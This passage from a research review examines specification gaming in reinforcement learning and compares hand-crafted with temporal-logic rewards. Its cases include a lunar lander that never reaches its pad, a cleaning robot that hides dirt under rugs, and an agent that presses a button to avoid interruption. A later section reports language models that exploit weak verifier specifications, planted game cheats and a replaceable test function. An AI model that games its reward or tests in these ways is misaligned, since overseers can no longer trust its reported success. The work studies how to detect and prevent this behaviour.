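A metric separate from the reward can detect that agent. Berducci, Adalat, Jiang, Creus Castanyer and their co-authors all used one, and Singh and Saha's distance measure served the same purpose when it revealed the slow Ant. But a low score doesn't show why the agent failed, and whether the agent is judged to have failed depends on what the metric measures.

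The bicycle that rode in circles and the navigation agent that kept turning to face its goal differ from the other cases because researchers saw the trained agents perform a particular trick and could explain how it earned reward. Neither study trained an agent on a logical reward. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's drifting cart doesn't belong with these two, because they didn't measure the drift. The robot that overshot its turning points under HRM and the carts that waited in front of an obstacle nearly qualify. Researchers described what these agents did, but the argument that it was gaming depends on calculations of their returns.

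### The lander that never reached its pad

The choice of reward strongly affected the results in Berducci's lunar lander task. An agent trained on TLTL robustness was safe in 92% of episodes but never reached the landing pad.

It's not clear what the lander was doing. It may have hovered until time ran out, since it has unlimited fuel in the preprint, or settled on the ground nearby. Berducci and colleagues note that it could land outside the pad, though it would then fail the task. The two safety requirements printed for this task are to avoid the obstacle and to stay within the horizontal limits. Neither covers contact with the ground, so under a literal reading a hard landing beside the pad would count as safe.

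This lander trained on a temporal-logic formula, so the question of gaming doesn't arise if reward hacking is only a reason to give up hand-crafted rewards. The lander failed completely when judged by whether it satisfied that formula.

How the lander that never reached the pad ranks depends on which outside metric is used. On safety alone, it scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.91 of the lander trained on HPRS. On safety plus target, it scored 0 and the HPRS lander scored 0.91. On Berducci's combined metric, leaving comfort aside, it scored 0.92, while the lander trained on BHNR, which reached the pad about half the time, scored about 0.76. If these two flew equally comfortably, the combined metric would rank the lander that never reached the pad higher.

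Someone who counts only named exploits would leave this lander out, because Berducci and colleagues identify no trick.

The test of returns gives another answer, which depends on discounting. With the scores assumed earlier, staying away from the pad was gaming under the discounted return that the algorithm maximised, but a failure to learn under the undiscounted return. This is true whether the lander hovered or sat on the ground at the same distance from the pad, because both would delay the bad score until time ran out.

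I find the test of returns the most informative of these, since it's the only one that asks what the agent stood to gain.

### Exploits that logic removes, leaves or adds

In the next table, "observed" means that researchers saw a trained agent use the exploit, "derived" means that the exploit follows from the reward by argument or calculation, and "claimed" means that researchers assert the exploit without a measurement.

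| Effect of logic | Behaviour | Under hand-crafted rewards | Under logical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can remove | Collecting a bonus in a loop | Observed: bicycle, navigation agent | Removal derived |
| Can remove | Trading a collision for speed | Derived: shortcut through the obstacle | Removal derived |
| Can remove | Stalling before the next goal | Derived: robot arm | Removal derived |
| Can remove | Drifting while the pole stays up | Claimed | Removal claimed |
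| Leaves | Breaking a requirement nobody wrote down | Observed: flipped Lego block | Observed: speeding race car |
| Leaves | Fooling a detector | Observed: hand that deceived human judges | Derived |
| Leaves | Exploiting a mistaken clause | Observed in calculated policies: agent that drinks forever | Derived |
| Can add | Neglecting masked requirements | Derived: possible if the designer uses a minimum | Observed in a mild form: slow Ant and humanoid |
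| Can add | Preferring wide margins to reliable success | Derived: possible wherever margins earn reward | Derived |
| Can add | Putting off a bad final score | Derived: possible with any late penalty | Caution observed, incentive derived: lander |

No experiment in the first four rows trained one agent on the leaky reward and another on a formula, then showed that the formula removed the exploit. Changing a hand-crafted bonus fixed the navigation agent's behavior. Logic-based rewards can also allow loops, such as the grab-and-release loop in one published reward machine.

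The wording of the formula matters even in the standard example of the office robot that makes messes to clean them up, which Li and colleagues take from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues. If the designer writes "eventually pick up some rubbish" and the office starts clean, the robot still has to make a mess to satisfy the formula. It gains nothing from a second mess, so the formula limits the exploit to one. Writing "at the end, the floor is clean" instead would remove the incentive to make a mess.

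Collisions are a harder test, because a formula is supposed to ensure that no gain elsewhere can make up for one. In Berducci's experiments, agents trained on TLTL were safe less often than those trained on the expert reward in five of the eight tasks, more often in two and equally often in one. Agents trained on BHNR were safe less often than those trained on the expert reward in all eight. As with the cart that dropped its pole, a crash close to the target can have a higher robustness score than a safe failure far from it, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to succeed may have reason to take risks.

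For the drifting cart, the temporal-logic formula differed from the hand-crafted reward in both its limits, which were tighter, and its scores, which were graded. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh considered tightening the limits in the hand-crafted reward, but argued that the agent would then find too few rewarded states and take longer to train. A hand-crafted reward with the formula's limits and a smooth score might have worked as well as the formula, but they didn't test one.

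The best evidence for an exploit that survives is the race car that broke its speed limit when Berducci and colleagues left out the comfort requirements. A formula can usually be satisfied in many ways. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards*, Liao describes work by Ding and colleagues, who found that more than one policy may maximise the probability of satisfying a formula. They minimised a separate quantity, such as the distance a robot travels, while enforcing the formula. This narrows the choice of policies, but a person again has to decide what to measure.

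There is less evidence on detectors. Among these cases, the simulated hand is the only trained agent that fooled one, and its detector was a human judge.

### Masking and margins

Researchers disagree about whether masking is a fault. Li and colleagues present it as an advantage, since the agent concentrates on whatever is holding it back when only the worst margin counts. Singh and Saha treat it as a defect, as do Berducci and colleagues. Both views can be right, because concentrating on the worst margin helps only while the agent can still improve it. Ant's height margin had a ceiling, so the agent could improve it only up to that point.

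Other ways of combining margins change the bargain. One that Singh and Saha tested, called AGM, first scales margins to between −1 and 1. If all of them are positive, it takes a geometric mean:

((1 + ρ₁)(1 + ρ₂) … (1 + ρₙ))^(1/n) − 1

If any margin is zero or negative, it averages the negative margins and counts the positive ones as 0. An arm that clips an obstacle by 0.1 while its goal margin is 1 therefore scores −0.05, whereas SSS gave it a positive score. Increasing the goal margin would not offset the collision, because positive margins still count as 0.

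AGM still lets a large margin on one requirement make up for a thin margin on another. An arm that clears the obstacle by 0.01 and has a goal margin of 0.9 scores about 0.39, whereas one with margins of 0.3 on both scores 0.3. Under ordinary robustness, the second arm scores higher, at 0.3 against 0.01. If the arm's movements are noisy, the first arm will sometimes hit the obstacle, so removing the masking has made a risky path score higher than a safer one. This is a derived exploit, and Singh and Saha report no agent using it.

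The preference for wide margins comes from maximising expected robustness instead of the probability of satisfying the specification. Researchers have long distinguished these objectives, and *Robust satisfaction of temporal logic specifications via reinforcement learning* presents separate algorithms for maximising each. Liao describes an experiment by Aksaray and colleagues in which a simulated robot had to visit each of two regions at least once in every two time units. The policy trained for robustness succeeded, and the one trained for the probability of satisfaction failed.

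That result mainly concerns learning, so it does little to answer the worry about wide margins. No policy can satisfy a formula more often than one that maximises the probability of satisfaction. If the reward matched that probability, the failed agent hadn't found the best policy for its reward. Liao's explanation is that robustness guides the agent by giving partial credit for getting closer. Wide margins would become a danger later, when an agent can already succeed and has to choose between a safe route and a riskier one that could earn more reward.

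### What surveys of the field report

Liao's survey doesn't discuss reward hacking or unintended behaviour. It organises the field around two technical problems: how an agent can track the events a formula refers to, and how it can get feedback before the task ends. The weaknesses it lists include sparse rewards, the manual scaling of margins and the labour of building automata. It concludes that temporal logic has crucial advantages over typical heuristic rewards for properties such as order and repetition. However, the comparison it highlights is Li's robot arm paper, which measured performance by the formula's own robustness.

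This silence is weak evidence about the field. Liao wrote the survey for a university seminar, and its latest references date from 2020.

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial proposal by researchers who developed SPECTRL, lists reward hacking among the difficulties of describing long tasks through rewards and says that temporal logic can mitigate these difficulties. The outline covers algorithms, software and proofs of what is hard to learn, but no experiment on reward hacking that would support this claim.

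Alur and colleagues also warn that turning specifications into rewards works poorly for complex tasks because learning algorithms are greedy. They recommend splitting a task into simpler parts and learning a policy for each. The warning fits Kwon's agent that may have got stuck fetching coffee from the nearer place. But Alur and colleagues treat greed as an obstacle to learning and don't consider whether the generated reward favoured the worse route.

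## Why controlled evidence is scarce, and what a controlled test needs

Reward gaming is easiest to identify when the researcher built the loophole. Osei (2026) built one for a simulated cleaning robot in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The study has no temporal-logic arm, but adding one would be simple.

### A robot that can hide the dirt

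The robot moves on a grid of 25 cells. Four are dirty and one holds a disposal bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt, carry one load at a time, drop it in the bin, and cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and this count is the proxy reward. At each step the robot receives the change in the count, plus potential-based shaping. The true objective is the number of loads that reach the bin, which the robot isn't given during training.

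Covering and vacuuming both raise the count by 1, but after vacuuming, the robot has to visit the bin before it can pick up another load. Suppose every trip takes three moves. A robot that covers all four cells earns 1 at steps 4, 8, 12 and 16, while one that delivers every load earns 1 at steps 4, 12, 20 and 28. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, and ignoring shaping, the returns are about 2.46 and 1.95. Covering counts as gaming because it has the higher return. Without discounting, both returns would be 4.

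After 500 training episodes, the agent's final policy covered two cells and delivered nothing. The sensor's count was 23, out of a possible 24.

Osei then added a constraint by penalizing the agent 2 each time it covers dirt, and another 2 if it is still holding a load when the episode ends. Covering a cell now gives a net reward of -1. The agent trained this way also ended with a count of 23, but it delivered two loads and covered nothing.

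Whenever a dirty cell stops looking dirty, the robot has delivered the dirt, covered it or kept hold of it, and the last two are penalised. The proxy, which is the rise in the sensor's count, therefore exceeds the true number of deliveries by exactly the number of penalised events. If a designer capped those events at K per episode, the rise could exceed deliveries by at most K. Osei proves this but trained only with the penalty, not with a cap.

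The two agents differed in more than their rewards. The constrained agent trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from recordings of honest cleaning. Osei describes using such recordings only for this agent. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the recordings during training and the agent's performance fell back towards that of the unconstrained agent, so the penalty alone may not have been enough.

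The results also come from one layout and one final policy per arm, and the figures aren't quite consistent. The constrained agent has one penalised event but no covering, so it must have ended the episode holding a load, yet the text says it abandoned none. For the other agent, Osei lists a rise of 2 in the sensor's count, but going from 20 clean cells to 23 is a rise of 3.

### Adding a temporal-logic arm

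The obvious formula for this task is "eventually always, no cell looks dirty", and a robot with enough rugs satisfies it perfectly. A designer could instead give the formula a label for "load delivered", but then the logic arm would train on the true objective that Osei withheld from the other agents. A fair comparison gives both kinds of reward the same signals:

| Signals available | Hand-crafted reward | Temporal-logic reward |
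|---|---|---|
| Sensor only | 1 for each cell that stops looking dirty | ◇□(no cell looks dirty) |
| Sensor and the robot's own actions | The same, minus 2 for each covered cell and for a load still held at the end | ◇□(no cell looks dirty ∧ not carrying) ∧ □(not covering) |

Comparing the two rewards in a row tests the effect of the notation. Comparing the two in a column tests what the extra signals contribute, and Osei's experiment does this for the hand-crafted column. The formula in the bottom row captures the intent exactly, because if no cell looks dirty, the robot has never used a rug, and it is carrying nothing, then every load must be in the bin. The formula in the top row should fail in the same way as the plain sensor reward.

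Bacchiani has come closest to running such a comparison. He used a task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which also supplied three of Adalat and Belardinelli's tasks. A robot walks to a goal through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption stops it for the rest of the episode. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. The designers want the robot to ignore the button, but using it can give a higher expected return. The reward is 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each of up to 100 steps. If the direct route takes 7 steps and the route using the button takes 13, the expected return is −28.5 for the direct route and 37 for the other.

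Bacchiani trained 50 agents on each of three rewards. With the environment's own hand-crafted reward, 47 agents pressed the button. None did with either of the two rewards computed from the formula "eventually reach the goal, and never press the button". But the formula includes the button and the hand-crafted reward doesn't, so the rewards differ in the information they contain as well as in notation. With the route lengths assumed above, a hand-crafted penalty of 70 for pressing the button would also have made the direct route the better choice.

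### Why researchers have run so few comparisons

According to Bacchiani, researchers studying logical rewards mainly test whether a method improves satisfaction, return, sample efficiency or generalisation. Those studying faster learning have little reason to work out what their worst agents gained by misbehaving. This explains why they haven't looked, but they could do so without training anything new, by scoring the trajectories they already have under each arm's reward.

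An independent metric is harder to find. Berducci and colleagues wanted an "external, unbiased" metric, yet they built it from the same requirements as their reward. Leike and colleagues did better by giving each environment a performance function that the agent never sees. In the corridor, this function counts only uninterrupted episodes, so the direct route scores 43 and the route past the button scores 37. With some tuning, two standard learning algorithms earned the visible reward quite well but scored badly on the hidden function in tasks where it differs from the reward.

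Leike and colleagues acknowledge that each function suits only its own environment. The one for the corridor can also fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. Still, their work shows that independent evaluation is feasible in a small world. It is harder for a walking robot, because nobody can list in advance everything the robot shouldn't do.

Differences in how easily agents learn from each reward are a harder problem, and Bacchiani's results show how misleading they can be. He computed two rewards from the same formula for a task in which the agent has to visit coloured squares in order on a nine-by-nine grid with walls and bombs. One reward is given only at the end, if the agent has satisfied the formula, and the other adds a potential-based bonus for progress. With the bonus, all 28 agents learned to satisfy the formula. Without it, none of 28 did, even in checks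 of up to 2 million episodes. Both rewards have the same best policies and neither favours misbehaviour more than the other, so the whole difference comes from learning.

In another of his tasks, an agent has to reach some gold, and picking up whisky on the way makes its later actions unreliable. The formula requires it to reach the gold without touching the whisky. All 50 agents trained on each formula-based reward learned to satisfy the formula every time, but only 27 of the 50 trained on the environment's own reward did. The best policy under the environment's own reward also avoids the whisky, and those agents recovered with more training, so the other 23 had failed to learn rather than gamed the reward. The gap could easily be mistaken for evidence that logic prevents gaming.

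Agents can also get identical scores for different reasons. In a third task, a shortcut crosses a tile that brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present, and the formula forbids crossing it when the supervisor is absent. Agents trained on the environment's reward and agents trained on the end-of-episode formula reward both satisfied the formula in half of their episodes. The first group was gaming its reward, because the shortcut earns more when the supervisor is absent. The second group had failed to learn, because it could have doubled its reward by satisfying the formula every time.

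Much recent research on reward hacking concerns language models instead. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts language-model agents in the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures gaming in eight settings, but it tests models already in use and does not vary the reward that trained them.

This shift can't be the main reason for the gap, because the gap is older. Li and colleagues published their robot arm experiments in 2016, long before most of this work. Language-model research has also produced an observed case of a model gaming a formal specification, which the robotics papers lack. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned reward when a verifier confirmed that its program met a formal specification. Some specifications were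 too weak, and the model met them with trivial programs. One specification included a helper function that computed the required answer, so the model could earn full reward by returning the helper's result. The verifier worked correctly in these cases, but the specifications were incomplete.

### Exploits that a program can count

A comparison of logical and hand-crafted rewards could also borrow methods from language-model research. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship. They gave each model a simulated file system that contained, depending on the game, the solution, source code with a bug, or files that let the model read or alter its opponent's instructions. A program flags every use of a planted exploit, so nobody has to read transcripts or ask another model to judge them.

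Roth and colleagues tested 12 language models, each for five sets of three games in every environment. On average, the models used a planted exploit in 17.2% of the sets, with rates ranging from 3.8% for altering the opponent's instructions to 34.8% for the bugs. In games where they did not cheat, the models won 52.1% of the time on average. Reporting the two figures separately distinguishes skill from gaming, which a single success rate can't do.

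In further tests on three of the games, most models cheated more as the game got harder. If the same holds for trained agents, a reward that is hard to learn from could produce more specification gaming as well as more failures to learn.

Roth and colleagues note that a model may open a file out of curiosity, or trigger a bug by accident, so a flag doesn't prove that the model meant to cheat. They also tested models that had already been trained, so they could compare models and prompts but not training rewards.

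*Steering RL Training* does compare training conditions. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, learned to solve programming problems in an environment where it could replace the function that tested its code. Models trained with this loophole exploited it in about 79% of their answers on evaluation problems, while models trained without it almost never did. Answers were checked against the original tests, which the model couldn't alter. This is close to the design that the comparison needs, but it lacks a temporal-logic reward and has only three runs per condition.

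### When equal success hides unequal clauses

Checking only whether a formula holds can miss differences between agents that all succeed. Bacchiani tested this on his grid, where an agent that steps on the activation square must later visit the reset square. He asked whether each successful episode would still satisfy the formula if resetting were impossible. If so, the reset clause had played no part in the agent's success.

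One study trained 50 agents on each of three rewards, and they all earned the same task return. Agents rewarded only at the end for satisfying the formula left the reset clause idle an average of 24 percentage points more often than comparable agents. Agents that also received the bonus for progress left it idle about 17 points less often than comparable agents. For agents trained on the environment's own reward, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

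If an agent always avoids the activation square, testers can't observe what it would do after stepping on it. Bacchiani recommends tests that force the agent into such a situation, which here could mean starting some episodes on that square.

Bacchiani proves that deleting a clause, retraining and comparing the agents can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. If some policy satisfies the full formula with certainty, it also satisfies the shorter one, so it is among the best policies under both. Any difference between the agents may only reflect which of several equally good policies each one happened to find. When Bacchiani instead trained agents on two incompatible objectives, one requiring the activation square and the other forbidding it, their behaviour differed sharply.

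### A design for the missing experiment

The cleaning robot's world would suit a first experiment. The experiment would start from a single written statement of intent, such as "by the end of the episode, all the dirt should be in the bin". The statement shouldn't mention rugs, because that would warn the people writing the rewards about the exploit.

Several people then independently write rewards from this statement. The researchers randomly assign each person to write either a formula or a hand-crafted reward. Half of each group can use only the sensor, and the other half can also use the robot's actions, as in the table above. Everyone gets the same amount of practice, time and trial runs. Each arm needs more than one author, because an author's skill and tools can matter as much as the notation.

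All the agents use the same learning algorithm, with the same number of episodes and the same observations. If agents in the logic arm can see which parts of the formula they have already satisfied, the others need the same information. For a fixed layout, there are only about 4,000 combinations of the robot's position, its load and the state of the four dirt cells, so the researchers can also calculate the best policy for each reward exactly. Comparing that policy with the one the agent learned lets them distinguish a reward that favours gaming from one that is merely hard to learn from.

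The researchers decide how they will judge the agents before training any of them. In this task, they can count deliveries using the simulator's own record, which neither kind of reward uses. People who don't know which reward an agent was trained on should also watch a sample of episodes, because a program can only count exploits that someone thought of.

The planted exploits should test the weaknesses of both kinds of reward. The rug tests whether the agent fools the sensor. If the robot can tip dirt back onto the floor, it can collect the same reward repeatedly under a carelessly hand-crafted reward rule. A stairwell that ends the episode if the robot falls in would test the problem suspected in the lunar lander, where an agent puts off a bad final score by doing nothing. A vase on the shortest route, which the judge protects but the written intent leaves out, would show what happens to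 unwritten requirements.

Before training, researchers should run scripted policies to check that each exploit works. Osei did this for the rug on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered dirt got the maximum count of 24 from the sensor every time and delivered nothing. A policy that didn't use the exploit averaged a count of 23.9 and delivered 3.6 loads.

The researchers then apply the test of returns to each flagged or odd episode and report the number of gaming episodes, failures to learn and ties. Without this step, a robot that covered a cell by mistake would be counted as gaming its reward.

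### How many runs it would take

Suppose 30% of runs with hand-crafted rewards end in gaming and logic reduces this to 10%. The standard calculation for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs needed in each arm:

n = (1.96·√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84·√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9))² / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 0.2 is the average of the two rates. An exact test, which is more reliable with small counts, requires about 72 runs per arm. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 435 per arm.

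Berducci and colleagues averaged their learning curves over ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds. With ten runs per arm, an exact test would detect a fall from 30% to 10% in the share of runs that end in gaming only about 6% of the time. Even if no run in the logic arm ended in gaming, five of the ten in the hand-crafted arm would have to for the difference to be significant.

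Those curves were meant to compare average scores, and ten runs can be enough for that if the difference is large. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs for such comparisons and warns that the usual tests can misstate the risk of error when their assumptions fail. Smaller differences require more runs. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), when language-model training scores typically vary by about 5 percentage points between runs, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 99.

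With too few runs, identical methods can also appear to differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings on the HalfCheetah robot. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly.

Computing time is no obstacle in a gridworld, where Bacchiani trained 50 agents per reward, but it matters more for language models. A basic run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four high-end graphics processors, so 62 runs in each of two arms would take more than two weeks on the same hardware.

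Finding enough reward authors is harder, because runs that share a reward are not independent. Suppose half of the variation in gaming comes from who wrote the reward. Ten authors per arm would then provide no more information than 20 independent runs, however many agents the researchers trained on each reward. Matching 62 independent runs per arm would take at least 31 authors per arm. If the researchers calculate the best policies exactly, each author supplies only one result, so they need 62 authors per arm, or 124 in all. By comparison, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 practitioners for their study of hand-written rewards. Half of the 124 would also have to know temporal logic.
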